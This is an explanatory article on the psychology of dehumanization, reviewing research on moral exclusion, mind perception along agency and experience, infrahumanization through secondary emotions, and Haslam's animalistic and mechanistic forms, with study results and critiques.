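# Dehumanization: denying mind and feeling to other people

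## What is being denied when a person is dehumanized?

Dehumanization means perceiving or treating people as less than fully human. The term covers propaganda that likens a minority to vermin, hospital routines that treat a patient as a body to be repaired, and the assumption that foreigners feel less remorse than one's own countrymen. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first to explain massacres and later as a feature of ordinary social judgment. Much of their work concerns the mind, because people who dehumanize others often credit them with less thought or feeling.

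Theorists disagree about whether dehumanization is a way of perceiving people or a way of treating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dehumanization* (2025) distinguishes a harms-based approach, which defines dehumanization as treating people in ways that damage their humanity, from a psychological approach, which defines it as thinking of them as less than human. Traldi (2021), in *The Dehumanization Debate*, gives a reason to prefer the psychological approach: treating people as less than human just means treating them very badly, which is the conduct that a theory of dehumanization is meant to explain. Psychologists therefore look mainly for something in the perceiver's mind that might lead to that conduct.

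Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, mentions Greek torturers who called their victims "worms". The insult may have denied that a prisoner could think, that his pain was like their own, that he was a particular man with a family, or that anyone owed him anything. These are separate denials, and some are hard to reconcile with torture. Kelman (2005) observes in *The policy context of torture* that torturers assume the prisoner is guilty and has information the state needs. They credit him with memories, loyalties and plans, and they count on his pain to make him talk.

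The group the torturers belong to is their ingroup, and any other group, such as the prisoners', is an outgroup. Moral concern means giving weight to another's interests, and people show it by helping others, refraining from harming them and supporting their fair treatment. Blatant dehumanization is openly describing or rating people as less than human, such as by calling a prisoner a worm. Subtle dehumanization is attributing human emotions, traits or mental states to some people less than to others, which researchers infer from ratings that never mention humanness. For example, a respondent might rate how much guilt or nostalgia the people of two countries feel, without suspecting that a psychologist will treat a gap between the ratings as a sign of dehumanization.

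A blatant statement is clearly about humanness, but the speaker may be exaggerating or merely swearing. A subtle measure avoids that problem but depends on the researcher's inference that the missing emotion or trait stands for humanness. Most psychologists treat the denial as a matter of degree. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes a dehumanized person as someone who may still have many human characteristics in the perceiver's eyes, but fewer than someone else has. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith disagrees. He holds that dehumanizers attribute a subhuman essence to their victims, and that nobody can have an essence to some extent.

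### Early accounts from the study of mass violence

The first psychological theories of dehumanization came out of attempts to understand atrocities, above all the Holocaust and the massacre at My Lai, where an American platoon killed some 500 Vietnamese women, children and elderly men. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, began work on the subject with Lee Hamilton in the early 1970s, starting with My Lai. Kelman identified three social processes that weaken the ordinary moral restraints on violence. Authorization relieves people of the need to make their own moral choices, because a superior has already decided. Routinization breaks the work into steps, so people never have occasion to ask what it amounts to as a whole. Dehumanization excludes the victims from the perpetrators' moral community, so the perpetrators see no need to deal with them in moral terms.

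According to Haslam's 2006 review, *Dehumanization*, Kelman held that seeing someone as fully human means granting that person both identity and community. Identity is the standing of an individual who is distinct from others and able to make choices. Community is membership in a network of people who care for one another. Victims who lose both become interchangeable and stop arousing compassion. In later work on torture, Kelman cited interviews with Latin American "masters of torture", who came to see guerrillas as foreign agents once they had identified them as Communists. The interviewees no longer counted guerrillas among the people whom the state protects, but they need not have believed that guerrillas could not think or feel.

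Susan Opotow's *Moral exclusion and injustice* (1990) defines moral exclusion as seeing others as outside the boundary within which moral rules and considerations of fairness apply. People outside it seem expendable or undeserving, so harming them can look acceptable or even just. The definition covers both discrimination and genocide. Dehumanization is one of the extreme forms, but Opotow also lists milder ones, such as condescending to people who seem irrational and childlike, or focusing so much on technical efficiency that one overlooks the people affected.

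Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, was more interested in the individual perpetrator's psychology. In his theory, people acquire moral standards as they grow up, and they hold back from cruelty because they expect to feel self-contempt if they act cruelly. This restraint works only when it is activated, and people have many ways of keeping it inactive, which Bandura calls moral disengagement. They can redescribe the act as noble or give it a harmless name. They can pass the responsibility to a superior, spread it over a group, or ignore the consequences. They can also change their view of the victim, by blaming or dehumanizing him.

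Bandura argues that dehumanization works because empathy depends on a sense of likeness. People share the joys and pains of those with whom they identify, so they find it hard to hurt them without distress. Once a perpetrator sees the victim as a subhuman object without feelings, hopes or concerns, the distress and self-contempt fade. If this is not enough, the perpetrator can also attribute bestial or demonic qualities to the victim. As an illustration, Bandura cites Primo Levi's report of a Nazi camp commandant who was asked why the Nazis degraded people they were about to kill anyway. The commandant explained that degradation made the work less of a burden for those who ran the gas chambers. Bandura and two colleagues also tested the idea in 1975, in an experiment with sham electric shocks.

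Haslam found that these theories discussed dehumanization in connection with aggression and assumed that it goes with extreme hostility toward the victim. They also treated it as motivated, something people do because it relieves guilt, justifies violence or makes them feel superior. These assumptions follow naturally from the choice of cases. In a massacre, the hatred, the denial of humanity and the killing occur together, and a historian who has only the massacre to go on will struggle to tell which of them caused the others. Such cases also cannot show whether people deny humanity to others whom they neither hate nor intend to hurt.

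Haslam also complained that most of these writers never said what humanness is. If dehumanization is the denial of humanness, a theory of it has to define humanness, or nearly any insult or cruelty will qualify. He made exceptions for Kelman, who had named identity and community, and for Shalom Schwartz and Naomi Struch, who had pointed to prosocial values such as equality and forgiveness. Haslam proposed that people have two ideas of humanness, one that sets humans apart from animals and another that sets them apart from machines. Another group of psychologists approached the problem by asking what people think it takes to have a mind.

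### Agency and experience

Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to another being. Until 2007 most researchers assumed that it ran along a single scale, from rocks to adult humans. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested that assumption with an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babble.

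Respondents compared two characters at a time, rating on a five-point scale which had more of a given capacity. For example, they judged whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee is more able to feel pain. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities and included all 78 possible pairs of characters. Six other surveys collected personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. They were volunteers who had followed links from other psychology websites. Gray, Gray and Wegner report in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) that 64 percent were female, 78 percent white and 70 percent Christian, with an average age of 30. Other populations may see minds differently from this sample.

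The researchers then averaged the answers to give every character a score on every capacity. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together, they found two groups. One contained 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy, and they named it experience, the capacity to feel. The other contained self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. They named it agency, the capacity to plan, decide and act.

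Respondents rated normal adults, themselves included, highest in both agency and experience, and gave the dead woman almost none of either. The Harvard Gazette reported in *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) that they saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. They gave the fetus and the man in a vegetative state little agency and a middling amount of experience. They saw animals, like the baby, as more able to feel than to plan, but rated Kismet higher in agency than in experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, who have since collected ratings of newer AI systems, report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) that Kismet's agency rating in the 2007 results fell between those of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, while its experience rating was about the same as a dead person's.

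The evidence for two dimensions is mixed. The first factor in the 2007 analysis accounted for 88 percent of the variance and the second for only 8 percent, and some capacities, including consciousness, belonged almost equally to both. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had students each rate at least 40 entities, from bacteria to the United Nations, and applied nine statistical methods to the results. All nine methods indicated a single dimension in two of the four studies, and eight did in the other two. But the samples were small, and the studies covered only 11 capacities. Other researchers, using longer lists, have found three or more dimensions. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which examines how American adults think about infants and children, reports four factors, although every version of the analysis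 separated bodily sensation from cognition. The number of dimensions seems to depend on which beings and capacities a study includes.

A better argument for keeping agency and experience apart is that they go with different moral judgments. One of the survey's personal questions asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death. Answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and weakly with experience (0.22). Another question asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception* gives the five-year-old girl as an example of a character respondents especially wanted to spare. These correlations are based on 13 characters. Also, agency was defined partly as the capacity to tell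 right from wrong, so part of its correlation with punishment comes from that definition.

A being that feels nothing has no pain to avoid and no pleasure to lose, so it is hard to see why it would need protection. Blaming someone assumes that they understood the act and could have held back, which takes judgment and self-control. Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and a being that can do wrong a moral agent. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) contrast a puppy with a corporation in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*. People want to keep the puppy from harm and never accuse it of injustice, whereas they hold the corporation responsible and grant it few rights. The same division appears in public disputes, where opponents of animal experiments talk about what the animals feel, and people who want adolescents tried in adult courts talk about how well adolescents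 can plan.

Applied to people, the survey suggests two kinds of dehumanization, denying agency and denying experience. Someone who thinks a group barely feels should have lost a reason to spare it, while someone who thinks it cannot plan or control itself should have less reason to blame it and may feel entitled to make its decisions, which is close to what Opotow meant by condescension. The Greek torturers fit neither description very well, because they needed a prisoner who could remember and suffer. A view from the philosopher Adrienne de Ruiter, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits them better. In her view, dehumanizers often grant that their victims have feelings but deny that those feelings count against mistreating them. If that is right, calling the prisoner a "worm" placed him outside moral concern without denying that he had a mind, and a questionnaire about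 his capacity for pain would not have detected this.

### Three questions to keep apart

Research on dehumanization tries to answer three questions, and evidence on one is easy to mistake for evidence on another. The most basic question is whether people deny mind or humanness to others. The 2007 survey cannot settle this, because the characters in it really do differ in their mental capacities. A respondent who gives a baby a low score for planning is being accurate, not unfair. Evidence of denial would have to show that respondents rate groups of people differently even though the groups have the same capacities.

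When respondents rate someone as having less of a mind, they may only be expressing dislike. In the 2007 survey, the more agency and experience respondents saw in a character, the more they liked it, so a low score on either might partly reflect a low opinion. The psychologist Paul Bloom complains that researchers now apply the term "dehumanization" to almost any case of thinking badly of others. Vaes and colleagues reply that people also dehumanize targets they like, such as sexualized women, and that measures of dehumanization help predict violence and helping even after researchers control for how positively people view the target.

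Kelman and Bandura thought that denying people's minds and feelings clears the way for harming them, but the harm can also come first and lead to the denial. Gray and colleagues describe a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky credited cows with less mind than people who had eaten cashews. They also cite a survey of prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards or support workers did. Seeing inmates that way may have made the work easier for the executioners, or the work may have led them to see inmates that way.

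## Do people credit their own group with more human emotions?

Around 2000, Jacques-Philippe Leyens, a social psychologist at the Catholic University of Louvain, and his colleagues in Belgium and Spain began to test whether people deny emotions such as remorse and hope to other people. They studied neighbouring groups such as Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards. Canary Islanders are presumably as capable of remorse as mainlanders, so if each group credits itself with more remorse, the difference comes from how they see each other.

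### The human essence

Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, start from two familiar tendencies. People favour their own group, and they explain differences between groups by supposing that each group has an essence, an underlying nature that makes its members what they are. If people do both, they should think their own group's essence superior. Leyens's team expected people to see their own group as having more of the human essence than other groups, and called this infrahumanization.

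The idea of essences came from research on how people sort animals and objects. People think a lion has a hidden nature that explains how it looks and behaves, whereas they count anything that does a table's job as a table. Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues (2004) note in *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation*, a review by the researchers who proposed the theory, that people tend to treat social groups like species, even though groups are human inventions and so ought to resemble tables. The review quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on peoples whose name for themselves means "humans", which implies that neighbouring tribes are something less.

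The team asked students in Louvain-la-Neuve and Tenerife to list and rank the features that best define human nature. Both groups named mainly intelligence, language, and what French speakers call *sentiments* and Spanish speakers *sentimientos*. Hardly anyone wrote *émotion* or *emoción*. The team reasoned that each feature is necessary to be fully human, so denying people any one of them means regarding them as less human. They concentrated on *sentiments* partly because other researchers had already studied discrimination over intelligence and language. They also thought that a poor group would struggle to claim more intelligence than a rich one, while any group can believe that it feels more deeply. Demoulin and colleagues recall a South American immigrant who admitted that his people were poor and badly educated, but felt they had something Europeans lacked.

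Leyens's team was interested in ordinary relations between groups, whereas Kelman and Bandura had written about killers and torturers. The team held that people infrahumanize without being aware of it, and that they do so more when they identify more strongly with their own group. Haslam later made the theory part of a wider model that covers other human traits.

### Sorting the emotions

English has no everyday pair of words for *émotion* and *sentiment*, so Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues (2004) had to check whether speakers of other languages make the same distinction. In *Dimension of 'uniquely' and 'non-uniquely' emotions*, they gave lists of emotion words to people in Belgium, Spain and the United States, in four languages. Respondents rated each emotion on how unique it is to humans and on qualities such as intensity and visibility. The ratings agreed closely across languages and formed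 a continuum rather than two separate classes.

Primary emotions, near the animal end, are those people think humans share with other animals, such as surprise, anger, rage, fear, pain and pleasure. Secondary emotions, which people think only humans have, include tenderness, love, hope, guilt and shame. Respondents thought secondary emotions were less intense than primary ones, harder to see and less dependent on outside events. They also thought secondary emotions appear later in life and have more to do with morality and thinking. In a second study, participants responded faster to secondary emotions in a human context and to primary emotions in an animal one.

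This classification reflects popular beliefs, and a dog owner or a zoologist might dispute parts of it. Small differences in wording matter near the middle of the continuum. For example, the typical primary emotions include "happiness" in English and *joie* in French, but the team later used *bonheur*, which also translates as "happiness", as a secondary emotion.

### The task and its score

In the standard task, respondents first answer questions about how strongly they identify with their group. They then receive a list of words, which in one of the founding studies had 26 entries: pleasant and unpleasant primary and secondary emotions, the words "intelligence" and "talent", and some warmth or competence traits as filler. Half the respondents pick about 12 words typical of their own group, and the other half do the same for the outgroup. Nobody has to compare the groups, and no question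 mentions humanness. The researcher counts the secondary and primary emotions in each selection and averages the counts. In some later studies, each respondent describes both groups.

A single score expresses the predicted pattern:

score = (secondary emotions to ingroup − secondary emotions to outgroup) − (primary emotions to ingroup − primary emotions to outgroup)

Suppose that the average selections came out like this (the numbers are invented):

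| | Ingroup | Outgroup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary emotions | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Primary emotions | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The score is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Primary emotions are the control. If respondents thought the outgroup felt less of every emotion, and gave it 1.5 primary emotions instead of 2.8, both gaps would be 1.5 and the score would be zero.

Researchers need to look at the separate emotion counts as well as the score, because a positive score does not always mean that respondents denied the outgroup secondary emotions. Respondents who gave both groups 3.0 secondary emotions, but gave the ingroup 2.0 primary emotions and the outgroup 3.3, would also score 1.3. Demoulin and colleagues found a similar pattern when Italian students described Italians and Germans. The students who identified most with Italy gave Italians more secondary emotions and tended to give Germans more primary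 ones, but their identification had no effect on how many secondary emotions they gave Germans.

### Canarians and mainland Spaniards

Leyens, Perez and colleagues (2001) reported the founding experiments in *Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions to ingroups*. They first found that people attribute more positive secondary emotions to their own group, and then that the same holds for negative ones. The second experiment used the 26-word list with Canarians and with "Peninsulars" from mainland Spain, two groups with a history of mild conflict. Canarians have the lower status and are stereotyped as sociable but incompetent, while Peninsulars are stereotyped as competent but unsociable.

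Both groups chose significantly more secondary emotions for themselves than for the other, whether pleasant or unpleasant. They attributed primary emotions equally to both groups. The groups' difference in status had no significant effect on these choices, but it did affect how they attributed intelligence, which people also count as human. Peninsulars attributed much more intelligence to themselves than to Canarians, whereas Canarians, the lower-status group, rated the two groups equal.

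A third experiment named no particular emotions during the task, in case the earlier results depended on the words chosen. Canarian participants watched two series of numbers, one supposedly describing Canarians and the other Peninsulars, and kept a running estimate of the average of each. Depending on the condition, the numbers stood for levels of primary emotions, secondary emotions, or calcium, which the team assumed had no symbolic meaning. The final estimates for the two groups differed only for secondary emotions, mainly because participants gave low estimates for Peninsulars. No difference appeared during the first half of the series, when the calculation was easy and errors were rare. This suggests that the bias entered through mistakes, which fits an unconscious tendency better than a deliberate slight.

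### Evidence from reaction times

People choosing words from a list may still guess what the researcher wants. Paladino, Leyens and colleagues (2002), in *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions with the Ingroup*, used the implicit association test, which infers mental associations from the speed of simple responses. Words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys. In one block, ingroup names and secondary emotions share a key, while outgroup names and primary emotions share the other. Another block reverses the pairing. A participant who links the ingroup with secondary emotions should be faster with the first pairing.

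| Participants | Outgroup names | Emotions | Ingroup with secondary (ms) | Ingroup with primary (ms) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 Belgian students | North African | Positive | 826 | 883 | 0.66 |
| 22 students in Tenerife | North African | Negative | 759 | 800 | 0.67 |
| 21 Belgian students | North African | Positive | 802 | 875 | 0.85 |
| 15 French-speaking Belgian students | Flemish | Positive | 1,086 | 1,248 | 1.05 |

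An effect size of 0.66 means a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. All four results were statistically significant and of at least moderate size, although the samples were small. In the second and fourth tests, everyone did the ingroup-with-primary block first, so practice may account for some of their speed in the later block. Paladino and colleagues thought this was harmless because the order had not changed the effect in the first test.

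The test also cannot show which association produces the difference, because a strong link between North Africans and rage would have the same effect as a strong link between Belgians and remorse. Later experiments by Boccato and colleagues separated the two associations. *We are human, they are not* (Vaes, Leyens and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants were quicker to connect secondary emotions with the ingroup than with the outgroup, and showed no difference for primary emotions.

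### Status and conflict

The Flemish test mattered to the theorists because Flemish people are the majority in Belgium and have more political and economic power than French speakers. Together with the Canarian results, it suggested that people also infrahumanize groups more powerful than their own. But the two language groups have long been in political conflict, so the test could not show whether the effect occurs without such conflict.

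The team tested this with a card puzzle. Participants read a rule such as "if someone belongs to this group, then he or she feels this emotion" and chose the pair of cards most important for checking it. Each pair joined one of the groups with a primary or a secondary emotion. People are bad at the logic of such puzzles and tend to rely on their social beliefs. Across four studies, 29 percent chose the pair that joined the ingroup with a secondary emotion, and 19 percent chose the pair that joined the outgroup with a secondary emotion. In three of the studies, participants also chose the least important pair, and 35 percent chose the outgroup with a secondary emotion, compared with 20 percent for the ingroup. Choices involving primary emotions did not differ between ingroup and outgroup. The groups included French-speaking Belgians judging the French and East Coast Americans judging Mexicans,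 and Demoulin and colleagues saw no conflict in either case. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* (Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found the bias in six- and seven-year-olds reacting to national football matches.

The claim that status makes no difference has not held up so well. Canarians and French-speaking Belgians rank a little below their neighbours, but nobody treats them as outcasts. Vaes and colleagues describe a study in which Roma and Black people in Portugal listed human characteristics, then assigned as many to White Portuguese as to their own group. On the same task, White Portuguese participants assigned fewer to each minority than to their own group. In another experiment, psychology students in Padua learned that the university would give their opinions either 20 or 80 percent of the weight,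 with the rest going to medical students, who have higher status. The psychology students saw their own group as more human only when they had 80 percent. Low-status groups can therefore infrahumanize, but perhaps only if they feel they have some power.

### Why the theorists ruled out dislike

Leyens's team predicted and found that people attribute more secondary emotions to their own group, unpleasant as well as pleasant. Dislike alone would not explain this, because someone who merely dislikes Germans should attribute pleasant emotions to his own countrymen and unpleasant ones to Germans. The negative version of the implicit association test contrasted the secondary emotions despair, disappointment, guilt, remorse and shame with cruelty, fear, pain, terror and rage. Participants linked the first list with their own group, although raters had found it slightly less desirable than the second.

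In their third study, Paladino and colleagues also gave participants a conventional implicit association test with pleasant and unpleasant words, which showed a clear preference for Belgians over North Africans. If the emotion test measured only that preference, people's results on the two tests should correlate strongly. The correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that the tests measure different things.

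A better argument comes from an experiment with newly invented groups. The researchers divided psychology students at random, by favourite colour, or by whether they wanted to work with children or adults. Students favoured their own group equally in all three conditions when handing out points. They credited it with more secondary emotions only when the division meant something to them, as with colour or career. The points a student gave the groups were unrelated to the emotions they credited them with. This separates infrahumanization from simple favouritism, though the emotions were all positive.

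Familiarity does not seem to explain the difference. The theorists considered it because secondary emotions are hard to see in a face, so people might attribute more of them to those they know well. If so, people should attribute the most to themselves. But when Canarians described themselves, their own group or Peninsulars, they attributed more secondary emotions to Canarians in general than to themselves. When participants described themselves alongside their group, they attributed secondary emotions equally to both. In later research, the number of outgroup members a person knew did not predict infrahumanization either.

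The argument from negative emotions has a gap, because guilt, remorse and shame are unpleasant to feel but reflect well on the person who feels them, since they show a conscience. A respondent who thinks badly of a group might therefore deny that it feels remorse. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues regard this as a serious problem, since in recent experiments people attributed the more antisocial secondary emotions to outgroups rather than to themselves. They add that respondents may be thinking of a group's circumstances rather than its essence, for example when they assume that a disadvantaged minority feels humiliated. The founding studies do show a bias more specific than liking one's own group and disliking others, but they matched emotions for pleasantness, which does not control for how well an emotion reflects on the person who feels it.

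### Reactions to an outgroup's feelings

If people reserve secondary emotions for their own group, they might not welcome an outsider who expresses them. Vaes and Paladino (2003), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Infrahumanization*, report four experiments on this. In the first, employees of Belgian universities received an e-mail that asked for scientific help and seemed to have reached them by mistake. The sender was a researcher at either a university or a private firm, and the message opened with either a primary or a secondary emotion. The experimenters scored the replies for solidarity.

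University senders, the insiders, got warmer replies when they used a secondary emotion, with the average rising from −0.96 to −0.18. For senders from the firm, the outsiders, the average fell from −0.67 to −1.13. Demoulin and colleagues describe this fall as a decrease in solidarity, but it was not statistically significant.

Two of the other experiments tested whether people conform to someone else's judgment. Italian participants read how Marco, an Italian, or Almad, a Nigerian, had felt during the past week, and then estimated the number of letters on a screen after seeing that man's estimate. Participants stayed closer to Marco's estimates than to Almad's when the men had described secondary emotions, but the difference was not significant when they had described primary emotions.

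In the final experiment, participants pressed one key to move towards a man's picture and another to move away. On average, they moved away from Almad in 816 milliseconds if he had expressed secondary emotions and 939 milliseconds if he had expressed primary ones. Almad's secondary emotions thus made people quicker to avoid him, which goes further than the e-mail result.

A later study with misdirected text messages found a similar penalty. The sender, an Italian or a German, had been thrown out of his apartment and expressed either rage or resentment. Italians' replies averaged 10.7 words to the enraged German and 6.3 to the resentful one, and replies to the resentful German were also less positive. Vaes and colleagues connect these findings with research showing that official apologies win less forgiveness when the offending outgroup expresses secondary emotions. People may doubt the remorse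 of a group they do not think capable of it.

### Helping after Hurricane Katrina

In *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007) tested whether infrahumanization is associated with helping less. Two weeks after the hurricane struck the southern United States in 2005, they gave 238 questionnaires to commuters at a New Jersey railway station. They received 116 back and analysed the answers of 62 White and 29 Black or Latino participants. Each had read a news story about a mother searching for her two-year-old son. The story named them either Tanesha Johnson and Tyrell, to suggest a Black family, or Amanda Johnson and Joshua, to suggest a White one.

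Participants rated how strongly the mother was feeling seven primary emotions, such as panic and pain, and seven secondary ones, such as grief and remorse. All 14 were negative, and students in a preliminary study had found the two sets equally negative. Black and Latino participants rated the White mother's secondary emotions lower than the Black mother's (1.37 versus 1.77, with each emotion weighted by how human it seemed). White participants' ratings of the two mothers did not differ significantly (1.60 for the Black mother and 1.67 for the White mother).

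The White participants did not show the pattern. Cuddy and colleagues suggest that heavy news coverage of racism after the storm had made them careful, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results. Later authors sometimes miss this exception. In their 2012 review, Vaes and colleagues write that White and Black participants each dehumanized the other group, while Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues correctly note the exception in *The Ascent of Man* (2015).

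Participants also said whether they intended to volunteer for the relief effort. Among people who had read about a mother from another group, those who credited her with stronger secondary emotions were more likely to say yes. Their ratings of her primary emotions did not predict their answers, and neither kind of rating predicted the answers of people who had read about a mother from their own group. This is what one would expect if infrahumanization weakens moral concern. But only 17 percent of those who read about an outgroup mother intended to volunteer, so the finding depends on a few people's answers, and the study measured their intentions rather than whether they volunteered.

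The result also seems to conflict with the e-mail experiments, where secondary emotions did not help outsiders. Cuddy and colleagues point out that the e-mail senders expressed their emotions, whereas readers of the news story had to infer the mother's. Readers may resent a stranger's claim to be grieving, but if they infer her grief themselves, they have already credited her with a human inner life. If this is right, disaster victims from an outgroup could lose help by describing their grief, though the Katrina study did not test this.

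### Forgiveness and responsibility

Studies in places with a history of violence have found similar correlations. In Northern Ireland, Tam and colleagues found that the more Protestants and Catholics infrahumanized the other community, the less willing they were to forgive it. Zebel and colleagues reminded Dutch participants that Dutch UN soldiers had failed to prevent the massacre of more than 7,000 Muslims at Srebrenica. Participants who saw Bosnian Muslims as less human were less supportive of reparations. Pereira, Vala and Leyens (2009) caution that the Northern Irish and Katrina studies cannot establish causation. People who have already decided not to forgive may then come to believe that the other side feels no remorse because this belief justifies their decision.

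Castano and Giner-Sorolla found evidence for this reverse order. According to Vaes and colleagues, participants were told about past atrocities, and those who were reminded that their own group was responsible saw the victims as less human. Kteily and colleagues cite the same work as showing that infrahumanization makes people accept less responsibility, but the experimenters varied responsibility and observed a change in how human the victims seemed. Castano and Giner-Sorolla explain the result as a case of Bandura's moral disengagement.

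## How does likening people to animals differ from likening them to machines?

Infrahumanization research deals with one kind of denial, in which people credit others with fewer of the emotions they think animals lack. It doesn't cover a patient's complaint that a hospital treated her like a faulty appliance, because she isn't comparing herself to an animal or saying that the staff thought her incapable of remorse. Haslam designed his 2006 model to cover both her complaint and the Canarians' view of mainlanders. It starts from the idea that people use the word "human" in two senses.

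### Two senses of humanness

The psychologist Jerome Kagan, whom Haslam quotes, observed that people can describe a thing by listing its features or by comparing it with something similar. Kagan thought that most answers to the question "What is human nature?" make a comparison, naming whatever sets people apart from apes. This may be why the students in Louvain-la-Neuve and Tenerife answered with intelligence, language and *sentiments*. Haslam uses the term "human uniqueness" for such traits, which separate humans from animals and include civility, self-control and higher reasoning.

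The other sense, which Haslam calls human nature, covers traits that are typical of humans or basic to being human, whether or not animals share them. He compares this with how people think about birds. Wings are a core feature of birds but a poor way to tell them from other creatures, since bats and wasps have wings too. Similarly, curiosity may be basic to being human even though cats are curious.

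In *More human than you*, Haslam, Bain and colleagues (2005) tested whether ordinary people make this distinction. Participants in three studies rated how far each of a list of personality traits was exclusive to humans, and how far it was an aspect of human nature. In every study, the traits' average ratings on the two questions were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If people had a single idea of humanness, the averages should have been positively correlated.

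In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an article on this research by the people who did it, gives an example of each combination:

| | Part of human nature | Not part of human nature |
|---|---|---|
| **Unique to humans** | Imagination | Politeness |
| **Not unique to humans** | Curiosity | Timidity |

Other traits that participants considered uniquely human were "idealistic", "talkative", "artistic", "analytical" and "absentminded", so not all of these traits are flattering. The traits they assigned to human nature included "ambitious", "determined", "emotional", "passionate" and "sociable". Participants thought that human nature traits appear early in life and are common in every culture. They thought uniquely human traits were rarer, developed later and varied more between cultures, as one would expect of traits people acquire through upbringing.

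Participants also regarded only the human nature traits as essence-like, meaning deeply rooted and hard to change. This poses a problem for infrahumanization theory, which treats secondary emotions as part of a human essence. If people see uniquely human traits as a surface layer acquired through socialization, denying a group those traits is not obviously the same as denying it a human essence. To resolve this, Haslam suggests that people may believe two groups have different natures, as species do, and still think the traits that distinguish them come from upbringing.

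Haslam likens human uniqueness to the Enlightenment's picture of a rational, cultivated person, and human nature to the Romantics' picture of a passionate, imaginative one. Both pictures are European, and he was unsure whether people elsewhere would separate the two senses of humanness so sharply. In *Folk conceptions of humanness*, Bain, Vaes and colleagues asked 315 Australians, Italians and Chinese open-ended questions. The three groups differed in which characteristics they considered human and in how much they emphasized each sense. But In-Mind describes a study in three cultures where uniquely human attributes separated humans from animals, and human nature attributes separated humans from robots. The contrast with animals and machines may therefore be more widespread than any particular list of traits.

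### The two forms of dehumanization

Haslam derives a form of dehumanization from each sense. If someone thinks a group lacks human uniqueness, its members will seem coarse, unintelligent and ruled by their appetites. They may also seem childish or backward, since people think uniquely human traits develop late. Because these traits separate humans from animals, people thought to lack them seem like animals. Haslam calls this animalistic dehumanization. Infrahumanization is a narrower version that concerns only secondary emotions and only groups.

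When people think someone lacks human nature, they see that person as cold, rigid, passive, shallow and interchangeable with others. Haslam calls this mechanistic dehumanization because it likens the person to an object or a machine. The link to machines is less direct than the link to animals, because nobody defines human nature by comparison with machines. Haslam argues that the traits people consider basic to being human are also ones that machines lack.

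| | Animalistic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| What the perceiver denies | Human uniqueness (civility, self-control, moral sensibility, higher reasoning) | Human nature (warmth, emotion, curiosity, depth) |
| Nonhuman contrast | Animals | Machines and objects |
| Typical emotion | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| Where the other person stands | Below the perceiver | At a distance from the perceiver |
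| Usual setting | Relations between ethnic groups, attitudes to disability | Medicine and technology, between individuals as well as groups |

The emotions in the table follow from the comparisons. Earlier research found that people feel disgust at reminders of their own animal nature, such as excretion and death, so they may also feel it towards people they liken to animals. Haslam connects this with the humiliation that often accompanies animal comparisons, as when guards at Abu Ghraib kept prisoners naked. Machines give people little reason to feel strongly. They also have no place on the scale of evolution or development that ranks animals below humans, so a person who is likened to a machine seems alien rather than inferior.

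Haslam also expected the two forms to affect how people explain behaviour. People usually explain their own actions by their reasons, and refer more to background causes when they explain what others do. Suppose a patient shouts at a nurse. Someone who sees him as an animal might say he wanted attention, and someone who sees him as a machine might say his medication had worn off, but neither would ask whether he had a good reason to be angry.

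Much of the table was conjecture in 2006. Haslam based it on the work of historians, feminists and critics of medicine, and he had data mainly on the traits. He also thought the two forms could occur together. Violent pornography, for example, can present a woman both as an object for use and as something degraded and disgusting.

### Artists, businesspeople and other stereotypes

Stephen Loughnan and Haslam tested whether people connect the two sets of traits with animals and machines. They chose artists and businesspeople, expecting people to see artists as imaginative and spirited but lacking restraint, and businesspeople as rational and self-controlled but hard-hearted and conformist. They used the go/no-go association task, in which words flash up and participants press a key only if the word belongs to one of two categories, such as artists or animals. People make fewer errors when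 they already associate the two categories with each other.

Participants associated artists more with human nature traits and with animals, and businesspeople more with uniquely human traits and with machines. They also associated uniquely human traits more with machines than with animals, and human nature traits more with animals than with machines. This last result supports the model's central step, since participants connected the traits with nonhumans without being asked to compare people with animals or machines.

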